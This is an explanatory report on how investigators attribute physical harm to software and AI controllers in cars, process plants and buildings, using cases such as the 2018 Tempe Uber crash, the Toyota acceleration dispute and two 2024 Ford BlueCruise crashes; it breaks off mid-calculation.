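# Attributing Physical Harm to AI Controllers: Evidence from Cars, Industrial Plants and Buildings

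## What is an AI controller, and what does it mean to attribute a harm to it?

A controller is the software or device that reads sensors and decides what a piece of equipment should do. Thermostats, cruise control and the computers that hold a chemical reactor at its set temperature are all controllers, and most follow rules that an engineer wrote. An AI controller uses a learned model to make decisions, though it may also follow fixed rules. The model may be a small neural network for one machine or a general language model.

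Attribution means establishing from evidence the cause or causes of a harm. This is often hard with controllers, because a decision in software leaves no physical mark at the scene. An accident usually leaves a damaged machine and a person who was nearby, and people may blame either one for what the software did. People also make the opposite mistake and blame the software for a worn part or a driver's error.

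### The control loop

A car that keeps itself in its lane illustrates how a controller works. The sensor, a camera behind the windscreen, records the road. The controller finds the painted lines in the image and works out how far the car is from the middle of the lane and which way it is pointing. It uses these to compute a command, which it sends to an actuator, the part that turns commands into physical action. Here the actuator is an electric motor on the steering gear, which turns the front wheels and changes the car's path. The camera's next image shows the car's new position, and the controller uses it to compute the next command. This cycle repeats many times a second.

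In its simplest form the rule for the command fits on one line:

steering angle = −(k₁ × offset + k₂ × heading error)

Offset is the car's distance to the right of the lane's centre, and heading error is the angle by which the car points to the right of the lane's direction. The engineer chooses k₁ and k₂. If k₁ is 1 degree per metre and k₂ is 0.5, a car that sits 0.4 metres too far right and points 1 degree too far right gets a command of −0.9 degrees, a slight turn to the left.

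The wheels may not turn as far as the controller commands. A worn steering motor may deliver half of those 0.9 degrees. The next image will still show the car off-centre, and the controller will command a further correction. This feedback lets the loop compensate for small faults without anyone noticing. A list of commands therefore does not by itself establish where the wheels pointed.

The operator is the person who drives, supervises or can override the equipment, and can act on the control loop at several points. In a car with a Level 2 driver-assist system, as defined by the engineering body SAE International, the system steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road and stay ready to take over. The driver switches the system on, sets the speed and can turn the wheel at any moment. Because the driver's hands and the system's motor act on the same steering gear, an investigator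 cannot tell from the angle of the wheels alone which of them produced it. The investigator also needs the control status, which is the record of whether the operator, the controller or both were in command at each moment. In a process plant, the operator sits in a control room, enters target values, and can switch a loop to manual and move a valve directly. In a building, the cooling may run all night unwatched, and the relevant operator may be a technician who changed a setting weeks earlier.

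### Fixed rules, learned models and language models

The steering formula above is a fixed-rule controller. Given the same offset and heading, it always produces the same command, and anyone with the formula can check the arithmetic. Industry still relies mostly on such controllers, and very new machines also use them for low-level control. *End-to-End Language-Action Model for Humanoid Whole Body Control* (2026) documents one in the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 powered joints. For each joint, a rule multiplies the gap between the target angle and the measured angle by one constant, subtracts the joint's speed times another constant, and sends the result to the motor as a torque command. The rule runs 200 times a second. A separate control policy sets the target angles 50 times a second, so the rule runs four times for each target.

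A learned controller replaces some or all of the written formula with a model trained on examples or through trial and reward. Products often combine learned and fixed parts. In many lane-keeping systems, for example, a neural network finds the lane lines and a fixed rule computes the steering. Some newer systems instead train a single network to turn camera images into steering commands. Both kinds count as AI controllers because the steering command depends on what a model learned.

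Learned controllers have run heavy equipment since at least 2018, when Google gave a learned model direct control of cooling in several of its data centres. The model chose new settings every five minutes, the local control system checked them against fixed limits, and operators could take back control. In 2022, the control-system maker Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR reported that a controller trained by trial and reward had run a distillation column for 35 days.

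Many humanoid robots use one model to plan a task and a second, a vision-language-action model, to turn the plan into low-level commands, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) presented the model of that name as Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model. It has worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. One model ran the workflow of an Apollo 2 humanoid while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved its arms and hands to pick up loose metal brackets and place them in containers. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the project as a proof of concept. At a 96% success rate, about one attempt in 25 fails, and the failure could lie in the plan, the movement, the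 hand or the bracket.

General language models can also control equipment when they work as agents that look at images, write code and call tools. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested such models on ten household and light industrial tasks with a simulated Unitree G1. For each task, a model had five practice episodes and then attempted ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Performance varied widely between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra fitted a part onto a moving cart in all ten attempts, but all the models tested got a combined total of only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes.

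AI controllers are also improving quickly on real hardware, though from a low base. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in its index of robot control, ahead of every architecture designed for robot control, but still counts most real-robot tasks as unsolved.

How well a language model controls a machine depends heavily on the interface between them. In July 2026 Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a test by the data company Toloka on a real two-armed robot. When GPT-6 Astra steered the arms from camera images, it succeeded 90% of the time on the harder of two object-selection tests, compared with 30% for a conventional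 control stack. When the same model could only choose from a menu of ready-made movements, it succeeded 25% of the time on the easier test. Even a correct finding that the model caused a harm is incomplete, because the same model behaves very differently with another interface.

Laboratories and factories are starting to get a common interface of this kind, though so far only in early trials. Anthropic released the Model Hardware Standard as a research preview on August 27, 2026, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune*. The standard gives any AI agent one way to operate microscopes, liquid handlers, robotic arms and other devices with a programmable interface. Anthropic says a driver for each device translates simple instructions such as "get temperature" and "set temperature", and produces a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent may adjust, and which safety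 limits the system will enforce. Those limits can include a robot arm's speed and angles, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*.

One of those trials involved both a learned model and fixed rules. Anthropic's model Claude adjusted a laser, checked through a camera how the beam had moved, and repeated this until it had worked out the alignment. It then wrote a fixed script that aligned the laser as a single command, with no further reasoning by the model. At the quantum computing company QuEra, an agent likewise developed a controller that brings a laser back to its required frequency 99.3% of the time without human help. If a script like Claude's later damaged something, the controller running at that moment would be a fixed-rule one, with no model involved in its operation. An investigator who examined only the script would miss the model that wrote it.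 Provenance is therefore important. It is the documented origin of a command, model version or record: who or what made it, when, and from what inputs.

### Four candidate causes

When equipment under a controller does harm, the cause lies in one or more of four places.

| Candidate cause | Car holding its lane | Process plant | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment fault | The steering motor sticks | A level sensor freezes at one reading | A cooling valve jams shut |
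| Operator action | The driver jerks the wheel, or fails to take over | An operator opens the wrong valve in manual mode | A technician leaves a fan switched off |
| Controller decision | The controller follows a repair seam instead of the lane line | The controller keeps feeding a column that is already full | The controller cuts cooling to save energy while a room overheats |
| Outside interference | Someone paints false lines on the road | An intruder changes a target value over the network | An intruder locks staff out of the heating controls |

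Some cases are hard to assign to one row. A memory chip that corrupts a number inside the controller is an equipment fault, even though the controller issues the bad command. A camera that a mechanic mounted crookedly is also an equipment fault, though it raises a further question about the mechanic. If a camera worked as designed and the controller steered off the road because of glare from low sun, the controller's decision was a cause of the crash, whether or not the design was good. Low sun therefore doesn't count as a fifth cause. The rows for operators and controllers both include failures to act, because failing to send a brake command can matter as much as sending a wrong one.

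A "controller decision" can also involve a long chain of delegations. Du and Chen (2026), who propose *Audita*, a system for auditing groups of robots and software agents, point out that an instruction invented by a language model can pass through three delegations before any actuator moves. An agent's own diagnosis of what went wrong may also be poor evidence. In trials of the Model Hardware Standard, researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had to guide Claude to recognise that foam in protein samples was a physical problem, not a software bug.

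Several causes can combine to produce a harm. Suppose the controller follows a repair seam toward the barrier while the driver looks at a phone. The crash would not have happened without the controller's error, and an attentive driver would probably have prevented it. If so, the error and the driver's inattention are both but-for causes, meaning that the harm would not have happened without either one, and an investigator who names only one gives an incomplete explanation. The but-for test fails in some known cases, such as when either of two errors would have been enough to cause the harm alone, and handling those cases requires more careful definitions of causation.

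### Cause, fault and liability

People commonly use "driver error" and "software failure", which sound like findings about causes, to answer three questions at once: what caused the harm, who failed in a duty, and who is legally liable.

Whether someone caused a harm, breached a duty or is legally liable are separate questions, and the answer to one doesn't settle the others. A driver who is holding a phone when the steering shaft snaps has breached a duty, but the phone played no part in the crash if no amount of attention could have kept the car on the road. A driver who faints without warning may cause a crash without breaching any duty. In many legal systems, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. Du and Chen keep these questions separate by reporting each incident under the four headings of negligence law: duty, breach,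 causation and harm. Their format can therefore record that someone breached a duty and that the breach made no difference to the outcome, which a report naming a single culprit cannot do.

Du and Chen register duties for language-model planners and robot controllers in the same way as for human supervisors, so in their scheme a program can breach a duty. This is useful for keeping records, but the legal duties fall on people and companies. Even if a controller's decision caused an injury, its maker may have tested it badly, the factory's owner may have used it for the wrong job, or everyone may have acted reasonably. Du and Chen offer their results as an aid to human and legal judgment.

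Keeping cause separate also matters in practice because, as they observe, the machine's vendor, the algorithm's supplier, the company that runs the factory, its insurer and the regulator all have reason to blame one another. Attribution, as defined above, establishes only the cause. It has to come first because a court or an insurer that starts from the wrong cause may look for negligence in the wrong place.

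### What conventional automation can teach

Few accidents involving learned controllers have been investigated outside road traffic, because the controllers are too new. Many more have been investigated in plants, buildings and older vehicles with fixed-rule controllers, and these are relevant evidence because both kinds of controller work in the same control loop. A learned controller on a distillation column reads the same level sensor and moves the same valve as the fixed-rule controller it replaced. Either controller would act on a false reading if the sensor froze, and its commands would have no effect if the valve stuck.

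Gaps in the records also carry over from conventional controllers to AI controllers. To tell the four causes apart, an investigator needs to know what the sensors reported, what command was sent, what the actuator then did, and who was in control. Whether anyone kept those records does not depend on how the controller chose its command. Where investigators of a conventional system could not tell a bad command from a stuck valve, replacing the controller with a neural network would not have helped them.

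The comparison is weaker for the decision itself. With a fixed-rule controller, an engineer who has the code and the inputs can work out what the command must have been, as with the 0.9 degrees of steering above, and can point to the line responsible, although in practice the code may run to millions of lines and the inputs may be lost. An investigator can't work out a learned model's decision by reading its code, which mostly describes how to multiply large tables of numbers. No single number in those tables stands for "follow the repair seam". The investigator has to use replay, which means running the exact same version of the model again on its recorded inputs, either unchanged or with one thing altered. Even replay may give only a probability. Du and Chen assume components that anyone can re-run exactly, and concede that the same check gives only statistical support for models that run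 on an outside company's servers or whose output varies from run to run.

Older cases therefore help show how people confuse a controller's error with a broken part or an operator's mistake, and which records would have prevented the confusion. They help less with explaining the error once investigators have traced it to a learned model.

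## Why can a controller's error look like a broken part or an operator's mistake?

Suppose a server room overheats one night. Chilled water cools the room, and a motorised valve controls the flow. The temperature should stay at 24°C. By morning it has reached 38°C, several servers have shut down, and a technician finds the valve 15% open when it should be fully open.

Any of four problems could leave the room hot and the valve at 15%. The valve may have jammed there while the controller was commanding 100%. A colleague who worked on the pipes last week may have switched the valve to manual, set it to 15% and forgotten to switch it back. The temperature sensor may have stuck at 22°C, making 15% a reasonable command for the reading the controller had. Or the controller may have been in automatic mode with a correct reading of 38°C and commanded 15% anyway, perhaps because its model had learned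 to save energy on nights when the room cooled by itself.

| Cause | Command sent | Valve position | Sensor reading | Control status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck valve | 100% | 15% | 38°C | Automatic |
| Manual override | 15% | 15% | 38°C | Manual |
| False temperature reading | 15% | 15% | 22°C | Automatic |
| Bad controller command | 15% | 15% | 38°C | Automatic |

The valve position is the same in every row, so investigators have to use the other three records to tell the causes apart. A bad controller command differs from a stuck valve only in the command sent, from an override only in the control status, and from a false reading only in the sensor reading. If any one of those records is missing, investigators can't distinguish the controller's error from the cause that record would have ruled out.

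The records also need supporting evidence. A stuck sensor may log a steady 22°C, and only a second thermometer can show that the reading was false. The valve position needs a time stamp because some valves spring to a preset position when they lose power, so a valve's position in the morning may differ from its position at midnight.

### Weighing the four causes

Without a log, the technician has to rely on experience. Suppose the building's repair history puts 60% of past overheating down to valves, 25% to operators, 10% to sensors and 5% to the controller. These are the prior probabilities. Bayes' rule updates them with new evidence:

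probability of a cause = (prior × likelihood) ÷ (sum of prior × likelihood over all four causes)

A cause's likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if that cause were the true one. All four causes would produce a valve at 15%, so their likelihoods are equal and the evidence doesn't change the priors. Replacing the valve is the best choice, though it will be wrong two times in five.

Now suppose a log shows a 15% command in automatic mode, with a sensor reading that a second thermometer confirms. Such a log would hardly ever occur with a jammed valve, because a working controller would have commanded more cooling. The small likelihoods in the table allow for coincidences, such as two faults at once or an error in the log.

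| Cause | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck valve | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.0060 | 10.8% |
| Manual override | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 4.5% |
| False temperature reading | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.0020 | 3.6% |
| Bad controller command | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.0450 | 81.1% |

The controller's probability rises from the lowest of the four causes to about 81%. A partial log can be misleading. If the building had stored only the commands, a 15% command would be strong evidence against a stuck valve but would fit the other three causes equally well. With likelihoods of 0.01 for the valve and 0.9 for each of the others, the most likely cause changes from the valve to the operator, at 61%, followed by the sensor at 25% and the controller at only 12%.

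The priors may also be wrong, because a repair history contains earlier technicians' conclusions. If they recorded some controller errors as valve faults, the history overstates the valve's share and understates the controller's. If the history had put the valve at 64% and the controller at 1%, the same full log would have raised the controller's probability to only about 45%.

### Why suspicion falls on parts and people

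A restart can clear a controller's error but won't repair physical damage such as a jammed valve. The numbers in the controller's working memory disappear when the power goes off, and restarting the equipment is often the first thing anyone tries. If a technician fits a new valve and restarts the controller, and the room then cools, the old valve will seem to have been at fault even if the restart fixed the problem.

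People also tend to step in when something is going wrong, so the record of a failure often ends with an operator's input, which is the first thing anyone reading back from the damage will see.

Familiar explanations start with higher prior probabilities, and some are vague enough to fit almost anything. In aviation, "pilot error" has long been a catch-all. Jerome Lederer, a leading figure in accident investigation, objected in 1974 that the term did not explain why an accident had happened. He wanted categories such as errors induced by the aircraft's design.

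Finally, the company that made the controller often does the diagnosis, because nobody else can read the data. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, could not retrieve data from Toyota's event data recorders until early 2010. These devices store a few seconds of data, such as speed and braking, around a crash. According to NHTSA (2011), Toyota maintained that until then it had only one prototype reader in North America. A maker knows its system best but also has the most to lose from a finding against it. Diagnosis can also go wrong without such a motive. In the 2017 Triton attack, an intruder tampered with a safety shutdown system at a Saudi plant, and the tampering was at first mistaken for a mechanical fault.

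None of this makes the familiar explanation false, since valves do jam and people do press the wrong pedal.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an automated test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with its own automated driving system, an AI controller that classified nearby objects and planned a path between them. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The car was a prototype, so the case differs from crashes involving driver-assist systems sold to the public.

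The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, had an unusually full record of the collision because Uber supplied the system's data and a playback of the sensor readings. The following entries come from the log in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Time | Event |
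|---|---|
| 5.6 s before impact | Radar detects Herzberg; the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s before | The classification switches back and forth between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s before | The system classifies her as a bicycle, standing still |
| 1.5 s before | "Other" again, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s before | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible |
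| 0.2 s before | The system begins a gradual slowdown and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 s before | Vasquez turns the steering wheel, which disengages the system |
| 0.7 s after | Vasquez brakes |

The system detected Herzberg from more than 100 metres away but never identified that she was crossing the road. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object with no history of movement, even though she was walking steadily. When it finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed in this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent braking. The system gave Vasquez no alert when the delay began. By the time it ended, a crash was unavoidable, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own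 automatic emergency braking.

Vasquez's touch on the wheel disengaged the system before the car struck Herzberg, so she was formally in control at impact. A recorder that stored the control status only at that moment would have shown a human driving, even though the system had driven for the previous 19 minutes.

Equipment failure was easier to exclude. The NTSB found that the car's mechanical condition was not a factor, and the driving system reported no sensor or system failures. But the lack of a fault report is weak evidence about the controller's decisions, because the software was working as designed when it discarded the tracking history and paused before braking.

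Vasquez also made a serious error. Video from inside the car showed her looking down towards her phone for long stretches and looking up only about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen it. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that seldom fails. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

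Prosecutors, unlike the NTSB, assign fault. They declined to bring criminal charges against Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Authorities said she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on another phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at an Uber messaging program on her work phone. They also argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by putting her in the car without a second employee.

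### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the Tempe crash as one example of a wider pattern in which the nearest operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of an impact and protects the people inside.

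Elish's two main historical cases involved conventional automation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, and misleading readings led operators to infer that there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Part of the core melted. Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made that error, but the design of the control room had helped to produce it.

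In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, one of whom raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. When the nose was far too high, the computer rejected its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose, the correct response, brought the readings back into range and set the warning off again. All 228 people on board died, and American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish argues that certification rules encourage this focus because an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, which leaves the pilot as the only component that can officially fail.

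Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine with conventional software that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technicians escaped blame. Their screens had indicated that no dose had been delivered, so they had no way of knowing otherwise, and after months of inquiry, investigators had already traced the fault to the software by the time the press reported the accidents.

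How well the Tempe case fits the concept depends on how much control Vasquez had. Uber built in the one-second pause, disabled the Volvo's automatic braking and decided to use a single operator, yet only Vasquez was prosecuted. But she could have taken over at any moment, and the NTSB thought she would have had time. Elish's best reply is that people are known to be bad at watching automation for long periods and then reacting in an emergency, so they are likely to fail at a job that depends on it. The NTSB partly agreed when it called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Her inattention and the controller's errors were probably both but-for causes, and the investigators, who had the full log, reported both.

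### Experiments on blame

Elish chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they cannot show how common it is. Experiments can at least test whether people tend to blame the human when they know exactly what happened. The main evidence comes from five studies by Awad, Levine and colleagues in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020).

Participants read about a car with a main driver and a standby driver who could intervene. Each driver could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the standby driver wrongly swerved into a pedestrian. In others, the main driver was heading for a pedestrian and the standby driver failed to swerve away, so both had erred. Participants rated each driver on a 100-point scale for blame and, in the first three studies, also for having caused the death. When the driver was a machine,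 they rated the car itself or the company that made it.

When only one driver erred, participants blamed that driver. In the first study, they rated that driver's blame 64 points higher than the other's, and whether the driver who erred was a human or a machine made no reliable difference. When both erred, participants blamed the human more than the machine in every study.

| Study | Participants | Extra points for the human when both erred |
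|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared-control cars | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Repeat, with single-driver cars for comparison | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. Choice between hitting one pedestrian or five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Story presented as a news article | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. Same article, nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The gap seems to come from leniency towards the machine. In the first study, a machine as the main driver scored 68 when the standby driver was also a machine, but 57 when the standby driver was human, although it behaved identically in both cases. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient with manufacturers, and that federal safety rules might have to compensate.

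The last row of the table weakens that conclusion. Studies 4 and 5 used the same materials, so the gap probably fell from 10.7 points to 2.6 because the participants changed from paid online volunteers to a representative sample. With 2,000 people, the smaller gap is statistically clear, but it is still small. The participants also knew that both drivers had erred. In a real case the machine's error may go undetected, and these studies did not measure how much people blame the human when that happens.

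But *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), a survey of fire service personnel, reviews several studies with contrary results. Zhai and colleagues found that people held humans less responsible as the level of automation rose, partly because the humans seemed to have less control. Li and colleagues found that people held manufacturers and the government more responsible for a crash when an autonomous vehicle caused it than when a human driver did. However, the 2026 survey also cites evidence that people assign some responsibility to the occupants of fully automated cars, who cannot steer, partly because they expect occupants to foresee possible harm.

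These findings are compatible. More automation can reduce the blame on humans overall, but a human who shares control and also makes a mistake is still blamed more than the machine. The experiments don't support a general rule that people blame the human.

### The Toyota dispute

The long dispute over Toyota cars that sped up unexpectedly shows how hard it is to identify a cause when the records are incomplete. In the disputed cars, a sensor measured how far down the accelerator pedal was, a computer using fixed rules rather than a learned model chose the throttle opening, and a motor moved the throttle. If the engine raced, the pedal might have stuck, the driver might have pressed the wrong pedal, or the computer might have opened the throttle by itself.

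Mechanical faults caused some of the accidents. In 2009 and 2010, Toyota recalled nearly eight million vehicles in the United States because accelerator pedals could stick or get trapped by floor mats. At the request of Congress, NHTSA enlisted NASA engineers to look for an electronic cause. They analysed more than 280,000 lines of code, and engineers from both agencies exposed vehicles to electromagnetic radiation. The results came out in February 2011. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2019), NASA found no electronic flaw that could produce the large throttle openings behind dangerous high-speed incidents. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood went further and announced that there was no electronic cause.

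NHTSA also had evidence about the drivers. Between March and August 2010 its staff inspected 58 vehicles that had reportedly accelerated by themselves, and read their event data recorders where they could.

| Finding | Vehicles |
|---|---|
| Driver pressed the wrong pedal, or both pedals | 39 |
| Not a case of unintended acceleration | 12 |
| No usable data | 6 |
| Floor mat trapped the accelerator | 1 |

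In one typical case, a man in his thirties said his foot was on the brake when his 2009 Camry lunged from a parking space into a hair salon. The recorder showed no braking and an accelerator signal that jumped to its highest recorded level a second before impact. A fault in the car could explain those readings only if the accelerator signal and the separate brake signal were both wrong. In 29 of the 39 wrong-pedal cases, the recorder showed no braking at any point.

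The recorders could also clear a driver. One driver, whose Lexus ran off the end of a motorway exit, had reported braking with both feet. The data showed that the brake was on throughout and that the accelerator signal barely changed. Dirt patterns in the footwell showed where a floor mat had held the accelerator pedal down.

This is strong evidence about the cars that NHTSA inspected, but those cars were a narrow selection. A search of NHTSA's complaints since 2000 found 6,687 that probably concerned unintended acceleration in Toyotas. Only 2,203 involved cars whose recorders could store data from before a crash, and only 579 of those had crashed. The inspectors concentrated on recent crashes within reach of their offices. Camrys stored pre-crash data only from the 2007 model year, so the inspections provided no pre-crash data on drivers of older Camrys.

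Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy, objected that NASA's engineers had largely studied one scenario, in which the throttle opened wide, the brakes seemed not to work and the computer stored no fault code.

*Bookout v. Toyota*, tried in Oklahoma in 2013, concerned a 2007 crash. Jean Bookout, aged 76, was leaving a highway in a 2005 Camry when it sped down the exit ramp and crashed. She was seriously injured and her passenger died. Toyota blamed driver error. According to Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013), Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs, testified that there had been no pedal error and that the software had malfunctioned.

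Barr's explanation centered on a program that the court called Task X, which calculated the throttle opening from the pedal position. The car's computer used one bit of memory per program to mark whether that program should run. If an error flipped the bit for Task X, the program would stop, and the throttle could stay where Task X had last set it, whatever the driver did with the accelerator. Barr argued that the software had no reliable protection against this. In the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), he said that his team had found the malfunction NASA had looked for, and that NASA had never ruled software out.

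The plaintiffs also had physical evidence in the car's 150 feet of skid marks, which Koopman (2014), their other software expert, took to mean that Bookout was braking against an open throttle. Skid marks are good evidence of braking and count against the idea that she simply pressed the accelerator by mistake, but they don't show what held the throttle open.

Barr's explanation is weakest where it moves from what the software could do to what it did on that ramp. A second processor was meant to catch this failure. If the driver pressed or released the brake after Task X had stopped, the processor would detect the mismatch within about a fifth of a second and return the throttle to idle. Either that safeguard failed, or Bookout already had her foot on the brake when Task X stopped and kept it there. The second possibility is plausible because she had braked to leave the highway, but it depends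 on exactly when Task X stopped, which nobody could determine.

The jury found against Toyota, and the company settled before jurors could award punitive damages. The plaintiffs' lawyer said afterwards that the jury had been ready to punish Toyota, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013). A civil jury needs only to find a cause more likely than not, so its verdict doesn't contradict NASA's failure to find a flaw, and neither proves what happened in that car.

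The 2009 crash of another 2005 Camry had several possible explanations. In the federal case that followed, the two sides brought competing experts on the driver's medical condition, the brakes, corrosion in the throttle and the software, according to Midpage's summary of *In re Toyota Motor Corp* (2013).

No surviving record could show whether Task X stopped in Bookout's car. The flipped bit would have vanished when the computer lost power. The absence of a fault code fits Barr's explanation and a pedal error equally well, so, like the valve at 15%, it favors neither. The car's own recorder might not have helped either. A contributor to *More on Bookout-Schwarz/Toyota*, a discussion among safety engineers, believed that Task X wrote the recorder's data.

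With an independent recording of both pedals, the throttle and the running programs, investigators could have determined which of the two accounts was correct. They still could not have told from it what a driver meant to do, or whether a different pedal layout would have prevented a driver from pressing the wrong pedal. NHTSA acknowledged that pedal placement may make such mistakes more likely.

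## What have crash records shown about whether the driver or the car was in control?

Bookout's Camry left no usable record of its pedals, throttle or software. A recent car with a driver-assist system has several recorders, and investigators can often establish whether the system was on and what the driver did with the pedals and the wheel. In two crashes in 2024, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, a Ford system was driving, and neither it nor the driver reacted to a stopped car. In Katy, Texas, in 2026, a driver said his Tesla had been driving itself, but the data showed that his accelerator pedal was fully pressed. In Spring, Texas, in 2021, police wrongly believed that a Tesla had crashed with nobody in the driver's seat.

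### The two BlueCruise crashes

BlueCruise is Ford's Level 2 system. It combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for traffic ahead, with steering that keeps the car centred in its lane. On highways Ford has approved, drivers may take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph, but they must keep watching the road. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes, and the car alerts drivers who look away for five continuous seconds. Two separate functions, forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, are meant to respond when a crash is close. Driver-assistance systems that use cameras normally rely on a learned model to recognise vehicles, which would make BlueCruise an AI controller, but fixed rules also determine much of what it does.

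On the night of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra at 72.4 mph in a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45 mph. The Elantra's driver had stopped behind a disabled Toyota Prius to help, and he and the Prius's driver both died.

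Both Fords were in hands-free mode. The following records come from the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

| Recorder | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag control module, which contains the event data recorder | Last 5 s: steady speed, no pedal use, no evasive steering | Last 5 s: the same |
| Driver-monitoring module | Last 5 s: driver watched the road for 1 s in total | Last 5 s: gaze towards the windshield throughout |
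| BlueCruise module | Nothing | Last 2 s: system status, detected vehicles, small images of the road |
| Telematics on driving and BlueCruise status | About 10 minutes, ending 5 min 30 s before impact | Nothing from the trip |
| Telematics on driver alerts | Alerts 29 s and 8 s before impact | Alert 26 s before impact |
| Automatic emergency call | No call reached the police | Call began about 2 s after impact, with no BlueCruise status |

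Telematics is data that a vehicle sends wirelessly to its manufacturer. Ford designed these streams to evaluate BlueCruise, not to investigate crashes, which explains some of the gaps in the data.

The most serious gap was in the San Antonio crash, where the BlueCruise module saved no data. It should have saved whether the sensors had detected the Honda, how confident the system was, and whether it had classified the Honda as moving or stationary. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of electrical power was the cause. Police footage showed the Ford's hazard lights flashing after the crash, so the car still had power, but the module could have lost its own supply. The NTSB could not determine why the data was missing.

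Other evidence partly filled the gap. The driver told police that BlueCruise was on, and the telematics data on driver alerts recorded hands-free mode. The driver-monitoring module saves data only while BlueCruise is engaged, so the existence of its record was also evidence that the system had been engaged.

That module recorded where the driver looked in the last five seconds. His gaze alternated between the central screen (1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds) and the road (0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds), starting with the screen. The module also saved one photograph, taken two seconds before impact, in which his left eye appears closed and his right eye partly open. The gaze record shows him looking at the screen at that moment, so his eyelids may have been lowered for that reason rather than because he was falling asleep. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue.

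In the Philadelphia crash, the BlueCruise module worked as designed. It took readings every fifth of a second but kept only those from the last two seconds before impact.

| Time before impact | Detection in the car's path |
|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 s | Moving vehicle 71 m ahead, about 5 m to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | No vehicle |
| 0.4 s | Stationary vehicle 15 m ahead, confidence 0 out of 5 |
| 0.2 s | Stationary vehicle 8 m ahead, confidence 0 out of 5 |
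| 0 s | Confidence still 0; system has requested a collision warning |

The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. The stationary one was the Elantra.

Two seconds at 72.4 mph, or 32.4 metres per second, is about 65 metres of travel. Elsewhere in its report, the NTSB assumes that a car like this one can brake at 1 g, a deceleration of 9.81 metres per second squared, after 0.2 seconds for the brakes to build up force. On those assumptions:

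stopping distance = 32.4 × 0.2 + 32.4² ÷ (2 × 9.81) ≈ 60 metres

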